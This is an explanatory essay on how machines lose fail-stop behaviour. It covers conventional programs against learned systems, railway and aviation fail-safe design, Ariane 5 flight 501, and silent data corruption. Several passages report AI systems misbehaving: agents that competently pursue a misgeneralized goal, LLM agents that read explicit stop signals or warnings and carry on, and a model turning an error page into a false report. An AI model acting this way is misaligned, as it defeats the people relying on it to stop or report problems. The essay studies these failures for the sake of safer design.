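# Generalization and the loss of fail-stop behaviour in machines

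## The claim and the terms it needs

Fail-stop behaviour is the tendency of a machine to halt when something has gone wrong. In the strict engineering sense, the term applies to a component that halts on an internal failure before the effects become visible to other parts. A looser sense covers any machine that halts when one of its makers' assumptions turns out to be false. The looser sense matters for comparing conventional programs, whose rules people write, with learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. On one view, conventional programs halt when the world departs from what their makers expected, while learned systems keep acting, and this loss of fail-stop behaviour grows with the range of things a learned system can do.

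Consider a company that pays its suppliers automatically. Its first invoice program is hand-written and contains a list of accepted currency codes: EUR, USD, GBP and CNY. A Japanese supplier sends an invoice for ¥400,000, marked JPY. The program doesn't find JPY in the list, so it rejects the file and halts with a message. The supplier waits to be paid until a clerk has looked into it.

Suppose the company had instead bought an invoice reader trained on many past invoices in the same four currencies. The reader scores each of the four and picks the highest. The yen and the yuan share a symbol, so the yuan gets the highest score and the system pays 400,000 yuan. A yuan is worth roughly twenty yen, so the supplier receives about twenty times the sum on the invoice. The payment log shows an ordinary transaction.

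### Faults, failures and distributions

Dependability engineering, the study of systems that people can justifiably trust, has a standard vocabulary for failures. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, start from the functional specification, which describes what a system should do. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. In the learned reader, the fault is the lack of yen invoices among the examples and a design that has no place for a fifth currency. The error is the internal record that reads CNY, and the failure is the payment. Many errors never lead to a failure. This one would not have if a clerk had corrected the record before the bank acted on it.

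The hand-written program's halt is harder to classify. If the specification requires the program to reject unknown codes, the program delivered correct service. But Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe the system's function, and they count the absence of service as incorrect service. A company that meant to pay all its suppliers therefore suffered a failure in both versions of the story. The two failures differ in cost and in how soon anyone would notice.

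The learned reader's nearest equivalent to a written list of accepted inputs is its training distribution, the range and frequency of the inputs used to build it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, such as the yen invoice, comes from a different distribution. Generalization means performing correctly on inputs that were absent from training, including inputs unlike the training data. An OOD input need not cause trouble. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign. A reader that handles a new page layout correctly has generalized. It would be of little use if it halted at every new layout.

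Sometimes the correct answer changes while the input looks the same. For example, a new Canadian supplier may write "$" to mean Canadian dollars on an invoice that looks like thousands of American ones. Statisticians often assume that this doesn't happen. The covariate shift assumption is that the mix of inputs may change but the relation between input and answer stays fixed. Formally, p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where x is the input, y the correct answer, p₀ the training distribution and p* the distribution in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) calls this assumption very strong and untestable, and warns that it could lead to silent failures. A programmer can check for an unlisted currency code in one line, but there is no equally general check for a dollar sign whose meaning has changed.

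### The argument and what it requires

In these terms the claim is an argument with four premises:

1. Narrow programs tend to halt when the world violates one of their assumptions.
2. A learned system returns an output for every input and does not by itself mark the unfamiliar ones.
3. Broader generalization extends capable action to more unfamiliar inputs without extending the ability to stop.
4. Carrying on in unfamiliar conditions does more harm than stopping.

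Broader generalization therefore removes a protection.

The invoice example illustrates only part of the claim. Both invoice systems are narrow, so the example compares written rules with learning, but not narrow systems with broad ones. The full claim needs separate evidence about learning and about breadth.

A narrow program halts on a violated assumption only if a programmer foresaw the violation, wrote a check for it and made the program stop when the check fails. The yen invoice meets these conditions, but the Canadian invoice does not, because a hand-written program that maps "$" to US dollars would pay the wrong amount without any message. The premise is therefore about frequency, and it depends on how many of the violations that occur in practice programmers foresaw. Rabanser and colleagues note that compilers catch many classic bugs and that others trigger warnings at run time, but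 that software with an uncaught error may misbehave without alerting anyone.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system built on large language models (LLMs). Only four involved a model inventing content. The other 18 had causes such as suppressed error messages, skipped deployment steps and wrong assumptions about the environment. In one case, a component could not find a registry file, fell back to an unfiltered mode and stayed there for five days while every unit test passed. Wu selected incidents because they were silent, so the count cannot show how often ordinary code halts when it fails.

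The premise about learned systems has two parts, and either could be false while the other is true. The first is that a system returns an output for every input, which depends on what outputs its designers allow. One of the invoice reader's four scores is always the highest, so it always returns an answer, but a reader with a fifth option, "none of these", could decline if its training had taught it when to. The second part is that a system does not by itself mark unfamiliar inputs. This would be false if its scores reliably dropped on them, even if nobody had built anything to act on the drop. The words "by itself" allow for a separate detector.

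LLM agents, which carry out tasks by calling external tools, can detect a problem and still not stop. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports experiments with tools that return wrong data without an error message. When a monitor attached a warning to a suspect result, the agents' stated confidence fell and many of them mentioned the warning, but by default they still gave a number. A short prompt allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. A faulty tool differs from an unfamiliar input, but the result suggests that a failure to stop can be due as much to the answers an agent is allowed to give as to a failure to detect the problem.

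A learned component can also treat another component's stop signal as ordinary input and carry on. In one of Wu's incidents, a logging bug saved an HTTP error page in a cache that a language model later used as source material. The model wrote an industry analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour, in which a system turns an internal error into coherent but false output, "fail-plausible". A team that monitors only latency and error rates may miss such a failure. According to the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a system can remain available and return technically valid responses while its predictive performance or safety deteriorates.

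The premise about broader generalization has to concern inputs on which a system stays competent but is wrong. If generalization means correct performance on new inputs, then more of it means more correct answers, and it is hard to see what protection has been lost. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) deliberately produced cases of competent but wrong behaviour. The researchers used reward to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization and contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and getting stuck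 is a crude way of stopping.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) builds the same contrast into its definition, which requires that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting while its behaviour fits some other goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) explains how greater competence could make matters worse. A system might plan using one model of how the world changes and another of what is desirable. Improving its model of the world would probably reduce incompetent behaviour in new conditions. But if its model of what is desirable is systematically biased, a better model of the world also lets it plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

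In the CoinRun experiments, however, agents pursued the coin far more reliably when its position was random in just 2% of training levels. More varied training can therefore shrink the set of inputs on which a system is competent and wrong. For the premise to hold, growing competence must enlarge that set faster than better training shrinks it, and the system's ability to stop must not improve enough to offset that growth.

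*AgentAbstain* (2026) provides some suggestive evidence on that last condition, from a qualitative analysis of 25 cases involving current agents. Models respond reliably to explicit stop signals such as tool errors, but miss implicit ones such as a spatial impossibility in the task. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, fails through what *AgentAbstain* calls over-capability. Some models read an explicit signal and carried on anyway, so *AgentAbstain* separates failures of awareness from failures of compliance. These cases can show that the patterns exist, but not how common they are or whether they grow with capability.

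Claiming that carrying on does more harm than stopping requires weighing the harm of each. A late payment may cost the company a fee, while a payment twenty times too large may be hard to recover, so for invoices stopping does less harm. Elsewhere it depends on whether the system has a safe state, a condition it can enter and remain in without causing harm, and whether it can get there in time. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, works through the case of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. With a quarter of a second's delay, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, it needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view and leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance, the robot should refuse the motion before it reaches that speed.

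The word "removes" in the conclusion implies that a protection was in place and that nobody has replaced it, which the premises do not establish. The company could keep the learned reader and check its output against the old list of currency codes before it reaches the bank. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reject the inference that more capable AI is necessarily more dangerous for a related reason, because how severe the risk is also depends on a system's autonomy, its access to the outside world and the safeguards around it.

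### Three meanings of "halt"

A crash, a deliberate refusal and a handover to a person can all be called a halt. In a crash, the program reaches a condition it cannot handle and its process ends. The timing is unplanned, so a crash halfway through a batch of payments can leave some suppliers paid and others unpaid. In a refusal, a check that somebody wrote makes the program reject an input, such as an invoice in yen, and the program can then process the next one. A handover sends the invoice to a clerk, and it works only if the clerk is available and has enough time and information to decide.

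The distinction affects what counts as evidence. Frequent crashes would show that programs stop, but a crash protects people only if it happens to come before the damage. A language model that replies that it cannot determine the currency has refused, even though no process has halted. Barak Or lists five decisions that a runtime check can make about a proposed action: authorize, modify, block, fall back or escalate. Blocking is a refusal and escalating is a handover. A crash is not on the list because it is not a decision. Avižienis and colleagues likewise distinguish a shutdown, which an authorized party intends, from an outage, which a failure causes. An agent's surroundings may also stop an action. If insufficient funds block a harmful payment, the safe outcome is not evidence that the agent would have declined to make it. *AgentAbstain* also raises this problem of attribution.

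### Where the parts of the claim come from

The worry about machines that miss their own limits is older than modern machine learning. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) described expert systems, which encode a specialist's knowledge as rules, as "brittle", meaning that they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had contemplated and usually failed to recognize their own limitations. His example was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections. MYCIN refused bacteria it had no entry for by answering "unrecognized response", but it gave dangerously incomplete advice on a cholera case.

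Later writers applied the word to learned systems. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) says that brittleness occurs when an algorithm cannot generalize or adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions, as when snow partly covers the lane markings that a driverless car relies on. Neither definition implies that a brittle system halts.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, describes the problem of distributional change, in which a model trains on one distribution, p₀, and then operates on another, p*. They wrote that systems in these conditions may perform poorly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Some of them had seen speech recognizers trained on clean recordings make confident mistakes on noisy ones. They imagined an agent that overloads a power grid because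 it confidently misperceives a shortage, and they warned that safety checks that rely on learned components may fail silently. In their account, the underlying weakness is that most learned systems are sure to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, which is hard to check and rare in practice.

Amodei and colleagues set two aims for a system on the test distribution p*. It should often perform well, and it should know when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Broader generalization serves the first aim. The claim examined here, which Amodei and colleagues did not make, is that progress on the first aim outpaces progress on the second.

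No single author appears to have put forward all four premises together with the conclusion. Rabanser and colleagues come closest on the contrast between programs and learned systems. They write that one might hope well-designed software would issue warnings on unexpected inputs, whereas machine learning systems tend to fail silently, but they make no claim about breadth. Langosco and colleagues come closest on competence and harm. They suggest that goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than a loss of capability, because an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one risks only accidents.

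## Fail-stop, fail-safe and fail-operational design

The strict sense of fail-stop comes from research on computers that have to keep working when some of their parts break. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, based a method for designing such computers on it. They wanted to keep a broken processor from computing further, because it can pass wrong figures to its neighbours or overwrite records they depend on, and the neighbours may use the bad data before anyone notices. If every broken processor halted in time, engineers would have to plan for only one kind of failure.

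### What makes a processor fail-stop

A halt by itself doesn't get the work done. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, a paper of 1984, therefore required three properties of a fail-stop processor:

- Halt on failure: the processor halts instead of making a wrong change of state that other processors could see.
- Failure status: any processor can find out whether another has failed and halted.
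- Stable storage: part of the processor's memory survives every failure, and every other processor can read it. The rest of its memory is private, and a failure wipes it out.

Suppose several processors share a company's payment run and one of them fails after paying invoice 212. Another processor reads the failed processor's status and takes over. Stable storage holds a record of payment 212, so the new processor starts at 213 and pays nobody twice. An application that needs N processors to keep up with its work can survive f failures in this way if it has N + f processors.

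Some designs have no readable failure status, so if a processor hasn't answered within a set time, the others assume it has halted. Schneider points out that this works only if the processors' clocks agree. Otherwise two processors may reach different conclusions about whether a third has halted, and if the third is still running, it and its replacement may both make the same payments.

### Approximating the ideal with five processors

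Nobody can build a perfect fail-stop processor from a finite amount of hardware. The parts that detect failures can themselves fail, and if all of them do, the machine might do anything. Schneider's substitute is the k-fail-stop processor, a group of processors and memories that behaves like a single fail-stop processor unless more than k failures occur among its components.

With k = 1, the group has to cope with one failure. Two processors run the same program on synchronized clocks, and three more each hold a copy of the stable storage. Other processors can read only the stable storage, so a wrong result inside one of the program processors stays harmless until that processor tries to write it there. Schneider therefore put the check at the moment of writing:

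1. Each program processor sends a write request to all three storage processors, giving the variable, the new value and the time.
2. The storage processors exchange messages to make sure that they all hold the same requests. They need this step because a broken processor might send one value to one of them and a different value to another, which engineers call a Byzantine failure.
3. After a fixed waiting time, each storage processor compares what it has received. If it holds exactly one request from each program processor and the two are identical, it stores the new value.
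4. In any other case it sets a variable called "failed" to true, which any outside processor can read, and sends a halt message to both program processors. The stored values no longer change after that.

A program processor halts only when at least two storage processors signal it to halt, so one broken storage processor can't shut down the group. Likewise, anyone reading the storage accepts a value only if it appears in at least two of the three copies.

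Comparing two copies of the program can reveal a disagreement but not which copy is right. With three copies of the storage, a majority vote gives the correct value even if one copy is wrong. In general, it takes k + 1 copies to detect k failures and 2k + 1 copies to mask them, so that the correct value still gets through. The whole group therefore needs (k + 1) + (2k + 1) = 3k + 2 processors, which is five when k = 1. Schneider's paper gives the total as 3k + 1, which does not match the parts it lists.

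A mismatch between two copies doesn't identify which one is wrong, so the healthy program processor halts along with the broken one. Schneider proposed that both then run diagnostics, and that any that passes goes back into a pool for reuse.

The number of machines needed depends on how many groups can share their storage. An application that needs ten processors and has to survive one failure requires eleven fail-stop processors, each built from a group of real machines. If each group has its own storage, that means 55 machines. But well-written programs use stable storage sparingly. If three machines can hold the storage for all eleven groups, the total falls to 25, with 22 machines running the programs and 3 holding the storage. Running every task on three machines and taking the majority answer would need 30. If a storage machine can serve only four groups, the fail-stop design needs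 31, one more than majority voting.

The comparison catches only failures that make the two copies differ. Both processors run the same program, so a mistake in the program makes both send the same wrong request at the same time, and the storage processors accept it. Even on a flawless k-fail-stop processor, the learned invoice reader would still mistake yen for yuan. Both copies would output 400,000 yuan, and the payment would go out. The comparison would also miss the error in the hand-written program that treats every "$" as US dollars, because nothing inside the machine has failed.

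Schlichting and Schneider dealt with programming mistakes separately, by proving programs correct. Such a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it gives no protection if the specification omits something, such as Canadian dollars. The original fail-stop concept therefore covers faults inside the machine. Fail-stop hardware, however good, is no evidence that programmed machines halt when the world differs from what their makers expected.

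### Fail-fast, fail-silent and fail-passive

*Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) describes a closer parallel in ordinary software, the fail-fast module, which either works correctly or detects the fault, signals a failure and stops. Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which made fault-tolerant systems for businesses. Tandem's software detected faults through defensive programming. Each process routinely checked its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and stopped if a check failed. Processes shared no memory and communicated only by messages, so a fault in one could not directly damage another's data.

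Schneider treats fail-fast as Tandem's name for fail-stop, but defensive checks and comparisons between identical programs miss different faults. A defensive check on inputs can catch an unexpected currency code, which a comparison never will. A comparison catches any difference between the copies, whatever its cause, while a defensive check catches only what the programmer thought of. Fail-fast software may also take a short time to notice a fault, and it could send a bad message in the meantime.

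In Gray's design, a spare should take over within seconds when a module stops. Either a signal or the absence of a regular "I am alive" message alerts the spare to the failure. Gray studied seven months of failure reports covering more than 2,000 Tandem systems and estimated that the systems had had about 50,000 hardware faults. Fewer than one in a thousand led to a double failure or interrupted service, so halting and handing over to a spare evidently worked very well against broken hardware. After Gray excluded the early problems of new products, hardware accounted for 18% of the remaining outages, software for 25%, and administration, which includes maintenance and operators' mistakes, for 42%.

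The spare runs the same code, so whether it can take over after a software fault depends on the kind of bug. Gray conjectured that most bugs left in mature software are transient. They depend on something like an unlucky coincidence in timing, and they disappear when the spare retries the operation. Gray called these Heisenbugs. He called solid bugs, which recur at every attempt, Bohrbugs, and these stop the spare too. All of this assumes that a faulty program stops in the first place, and how often that happens has to be measured.

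Avižienis and colleagues use a looser definition, calling a system fail-stop if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. They drop the requirement of stable storage and distinguish two kinds of halt. A fail-passive system's output sticks at a constant value, like a broken thermometer that reports 21 degrees for ever, while a fail-silent system, such as a thermometer that stops transmitting, delivers no output. Silence is usually easier to notice, because a receiver can raise an alarm when an expected message doesn't come, whereas a constant 21 degrees is a plausible room temperature.

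### Fail-safe design

Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. They call a failure minor if the harm it does is about as large as the benefit of correct service.

Railways have some of the clearest examples of fail-safe design. On one common type of semaphore signal, a horizontal arm means stop and a raised arm means clear. A cable holds the arm up, and if the cable breaks, gravity drops the arm to the stop position. Air brakes work on the same principle, with air pressure holding the brakes off. If a brake line splits or a carriage comes loose, the pressure escapes and the brakes are applied, by springs in a truck and by a local reservoir of air in a train. Neither design needs a component to detect the fault, because losing the cable or the pressure is enough to stop the train. Both are fail-safe because a stationary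 train is normally safe, as long as the signals behind it hold back other trains.

Sometimes the safe response to a failure is to keep moving. A pilot landing on an aircraft carrier opens the throttle fully at touchdown, so that the aircraft can take off again if the arresting wires don't catch it. Many traffic lights have a unit that detects conflicting signals, such as green in every direction, and switches the whole junction to flashing lights, so that drivers cross with caution. For driverless cars, regulators and engineers use the term "minimal risk condition", which can mean being stopped at the roadside.

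Which state counts as safe also depends on the harm in question. Doors that unlock when the power fails let people escape a burning building. A vault's owner would want the lock to stay shut, a design engineers call fail-secure.

### Fail-operational design

Some machines can't reach a safe state when a failure occurs. For example, an aircraft a few metres above the runway in thick fog can't halt. A fail-operational system keeps delivering the required function after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level.

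Automatic landing is the standard example. *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), belongs to a set of rules for landing systems used in the poorest visibility. The rules cover both fail-passive and fail-operational systems. In aviation, "fail-passive" means that the system must detect and neutralize a failure before it significantly affects the aircraft's trim, flight path or attitude, not that its output sticks. The pilot then takes over. Below the decision height, the point by which the crew must choose whether to land, a fail-passive system may lose automatic control no more than once in a thousand approaches. Even then, the pilot must be able to abandon the landing safely from any point down to touchdown, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

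The standard for a fail-operational system is stricter. The chance of losing the whole system below a set alert height must be "extremely remote". After a first failure that uses up its redundancy, the system must keep working as a fail-passive system. EASA also requires special precautions to prevent redundant subsystems from disengaging at the same time. A head-up display used as the backup must not fail in a way that leads the pilot to switch off a working autopilot and follow the faulty display.

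A flight-control computer has even less time. Lala and Harper's *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* states that applications such as fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, need correct control inputs every 10 to 100 milliseconds. A spare that takes over within seconds, as in Gray's design, may be fast enough for a bank but is too slow for flight control. Schneider acknowledges that moving a task from one fail-stop processor to another causes a delay, which may make the approach unusable where timing is tight.

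*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a computer designed for this situation. Airliners of the time already used computers, but if one failed, the crew could take over its job or do without it. NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller margins of stability, and their safety would depend on the computer. SIFT, short for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance, was meant to be as reliable as the aircraft's other parts.

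SIFT divides the work into tasks that repeat many times a second. Several processors, typically three, carry out each round of a critical task independently, and each writes its result only into its own memory. A processor that needs the result reads all the copies and takes the majority value. A single faulty processor therefore can't affect the outcome, and the aircraft doesn't have to wait for a takeover. SIFT also records every disagreement, and a program called the global executive uses these records to identify the faulty unit and move its tasks to other processors. SIFT can then survive another failure, as long as enough working units remain.

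The faulty processor doesn't have to halt, even if it keeps producing nonsense, because it can't write to the other processors' memory and they ignore improper control signals from it. But voting among copies of one program, like Schneider's comparison, can't detect an error that all three copies make. Wensley and colleagues planned to prove mathematically that the software was correct. They also wanted a proof of reliability, because testing can't measure extremely small failure rates.

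The three designs compare as follows.

| | Fail-stop | Fail-safe | Fail-operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the design must detect | Any internal failure, before its effects reach other parts | Sometimes nothing, if the failure itself triggers the safe response; otherwise a dangerous condition | A wrong or missing result from one unit, within the control deadline |
| What happens next | The component halts and others can learn of it | The system enters a state that causes little or no harm | The remaining units keep the function going |
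| Whether a safe state exists | Not guaranteed | Yes, and the system can reach it | Not within the time available |
| What redundancy costs | Five processors to cover one failure in Schneider's construction, or fewer per group with shared storage | Often little more than a spring or a weight | Typically three copies of each critical task in SIFT, plus spare capacity for later failures |
| Typical use | Business transaction systems | Railway signals and air brakes | Automatic landing and flight control |

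Engineers often combine these designs. Tandem's modules stopped at a fault so that the system as a whole could keep running.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 relied on the same combination. Two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software measured its attitude and movement, one active and the other on standby. If the active unit failed, the main computer would switch to the standby. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units shut down as designed, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine.

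The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a failed number conversion in the inertial units. The units ran an alignment routine that was useful only before lift-off. Its designers left it running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from the older Ariane 4, where it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The value always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The value became too large to convert, and the software raised an exception, a signal that an operation has failed.

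The engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody had checked that belief against Ariane 5's trajectory.

The specification required each unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, saving the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down 36.7 seconds after the ignition command, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The main computer treated a diagnostic pattern from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered, and aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

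The units only partly met Schneider's standards for fail-stop behaviour. They halted, but the diagnostic pattern reached another computer and did damage there. Investigators recovered both units from the wreckage and found the saved details helpful, but no other unit could have used those details to resume the work. The Board judged the loss of the mission inevitable once both units had stopped, so even a silent halt would not have saved the flight.

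The Board traced the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. The rule makes sense for those failures, because a unit with a broken gyroscope should shut down and let the other unit take over. But the overflow was what Gray would call a Bohrbug. Both units still had working hardware, but they ran the same code on the same flight, so both raised the same exception and shut down. A third identical unit would have done the same.

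Flight 501 is also a clear case of fail-stop behaviour in the looser sense. A conventional program encountered a value that its makers had assumed could not occur, and it halted. This behaviour, which learned systems have supposedly lost, destroyed the rocket. The value was irrelevant to the flight. If the exception had stopped only the alignment routine, the rest of the unit could have kept supplying guidance.

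The Board recommended confining exceptions to individual tasks where possible and switching off the alignment routine after lift-off. It also advised against allowing any sensor to stop sending "best effort data". The European Space Agency's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists "no processor shutdown" among the changes to how the inertial units would handle a fault. Under that policy, a unit with a real hardware fault might keep sending wrong measurements, and with only two units the main computer can't determine which is right when they disagree. Best-effort data is clearly preferable to no data and certain loss, but a faulty unit should still shut down when a healthy backup is available.

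The same rocket also had a self-destruct system, which worked as intended. It fired automatically when the boosters broke away from the main stage, about a kilometre from the launch pad, and the debris fell on swamp and savanna. Destroying a rocket that has lost control is fail-safe for people on the ground, although it does not save the payload.

A fail-stop component is fail-safe only where halting is a safe state or where another component takes over in time. A takeover works only if the cause of the halt doesn't also stop the replacement. The hand-written invoice program qualifies on both grounds, because an unpaid invoice can wait and the clerk who takes over doesn't depend on the program's list of currencies. Ariane's inertial units had neither a safe way to stop in mid-flight nor a backup that could survive the same error.

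## Whether programmed machines halt on the unexpected

Ariane 5's inertial units halted because a number was too large to convert to 16 bits. They would have kept running if the number had been wrong but small enough to fit. To judge whether narrow programs tend to halt on the unexpected, it helps to know what can stop a program and which unexpected events do not.

### What makes a program stop

Suppose a programmer writes the invoice program without its list of accepted currencies:

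```
for each invoice in the batch:
    amount = to_whole_number(invoice.amount)
    assert 0 < amount <= 1000000
    if invoice.currency == "EUR": account = euro_account
    if invoice.currency == "USD": account = dollar_account
    if invoice.currency == "GBP": account = pound_account
    if invoice.currency == "CNY": account = yuan_account
    instalment = amount / invoice.number_of_instalments
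    pay(invoice.supplier, instalment, account)
```

The second line inside the loop is an assertion, a statement that must be true for the program to continue. Different surprises lead to different results:

| Invoice | Result |
|---|---|
| The amount reads "four hundred" | Halts, because the conversion includes a type check |
| The amount is −500 | Halts, because the assertion checks the range |
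| The number of instalments is 0 | Halts, if the processor or language treats division by zero as an error |
| The currency is JPY, on the first invoice in the batch | Halts in a language such as Python, because "account" has no value yet |
| The currency is JPY, on a later invoice | Pays from the account used for the previous invoice |
| A clerk typed €4,000 as €40,000 | Pays ten times too much |

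The yen invoice is a missing case, an input for which the programmer wrote no instruction. Whether it halts the program depends on its place in the batch. The last invoice passes every check because 40,000 is a valid amount.

An operation that seems impossible may not stop a program. Intel's processors raise an exception when a program divides a whole number by zero, but ARM's return zero. Under the usual standard for floating-point arithmetic, dividing a nonzero number by zero gives infinity by default, and the program continues. In C and Python, programmers can also switch off assertions, which stop a program when a condition is false, often so that the program runs faster.

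An exception ends a program only if no code catches it. A programmer could wrap the body of the loop in a handler that ignores errors, and the program would skip the faulty invoices without a message. Researchers who investigated 198 user-reported failures in large distributed systems found that 92% of the catastrophic ones resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. Many of the mistakes were trivial, such as an empty error handler.

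Some machines also have stops outside the program. A hardware interlock physically blocks an action unless a condition holds. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch cuts the power while the door is open. A watchdog timer restarts the machine if the program freezes and stops resetting the timer. These devices work even when the program's logic is wrong, but each tests only a condition that an engineer chose in advance. The oven's door switch doesn't cut the power if there is a metal fork inside, and a watchdog timer won't interrupt a program that pays the wrong amounts but keeps resetting the timer.

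### Experiments on databases and operating systems

Gray's fail-fast design relied on faulty programs stopping before they did lasting damage. In 1998, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan tested this assumption on Postgres, a large database system. They ran it on a simulated computer so every run was exactly repeatable, and compared what the intact program wrote to disk with what a copy with inserted faults wrote. The faults were of 13 kinds, ranging from flipped bits in memory to imitations of programmers' mistakes, such as a loop that runs once too often. The experiment covered 50 runs of each kind, 650 in all, and counted only runs in which a fault took effect.

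Postgres or the operating system detected the error and halted the program in 55% of the runs. In 44% the program ran to the end, and in the remaining 1% it went into an endless loop. In 46 runs, or 7% of the total, Postgres halted only after it had written wrong data to disk, so about one halt in eight came too late. The median delay between the fault and the halt in these 46 runs was 13.8 million instructions, compared with 4.3 million for all runs. Transactions, which undo unfinished changes after a crash, reduced the share of runs that left wrong data on disk from 7% to 2%.

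This gives the premise fairly good support, since most faults either left the stored data intact or led to a halt in time. However, Postgres contains an unusual number of error checks, and the researchers made it stricter by halting it at every warning. They also inserted defects into the program rather than changing the world around it. An intact copy of Postgres would have stored the clerk's €40,000 in every run.

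The Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University came closer to testing surprises from outside, because it left the software intact and gave it bad inputs. Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998), in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, tested 233 functions that operating systems offer to other programs under a standard called POSIX. For each type of data the functions take, they prepared a pool of ordinary and awkward values, such as zero and the largest possible integer for whole numbers, or a deleted file for a function that expects an open one. Ballista then tried combinations of these values automatically. On the ten operating systems tested, between 42% and 63% of the functions had robustness problems, which in this study meant crashing or freezing.

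Ballista counts a crash as a failure, but a crash supports the premise that programmed machines halt on the unexpected. The more relevant failures are the silent ones, in which a function should have reported an error and did not. The first version of Ballista could not find these. A test program can detect a crash or a freeze in any function, but it can detect a missing error report only if someone has described what the function should do. A programmer who wants a program to catch its own silent errors faces the same difficulty.

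Koopman and DeVale (2000), in *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems*, later estimated how often 15 operating systems failed silently when given exceptional inputs. Depending on the system, 55% to 76% of the tests produced an error code, 18% to 33% ended in abnormal termination, and 6% to 19% gave no indication of an error. Even on the worst system, about four in five of these tests ended in a stop or an error code.

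But an error code is only a number that one function returns to another, and the program that receives it has to check it and act. A study that traced error codes through the storage software of operating systems found that 1,153 of 9,022 function calls, or 13%, did not save the code correctly. Ballista's inputs were also easy to recognize as wrong. The most common sources of failure were illegal memory addresses, numeric overflows and attempts to read past the end of a file, so the results are little evidence of how programs handle false values that look normal.

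### Processors that compute wrong answers

All these checks assume that the processor itself computes correctly. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that designers of large distributed systems often assume a hardware error will immediately crash or freeze the software. The paper calls this the fail-stop assumption and reports that it does not hold in Google's data centres. About 5,000 chips per million are found to be defective after passing the manufacturer's tests, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally with a wrong result.

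The rate for silent corruption is a lower bound, because Google can count only the chips its tests expose. Among processors known to have the problem, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days. A company with a million processors should expect about a thousand such chips, though one with a single computer will probably never encounter any.

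Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a case in which rows went missing from a database. Engineers traced the loss to one processor core that computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer is about 156. The software used this calculation to work out a file's size before decompressing it. Because an empty file has a size of zero, the software treated the result as valid, skipped the file and went on to the next. A technical paper on the case, *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), reports that the company's engineers had found hundreds of processors that silently corrupted data.

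A check for impossible results would catch very few of these errors, at least on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips companies use to train large AI models. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions were infinity or "not a number", the special value for an undefined result, and the rest were ordinary numbers.

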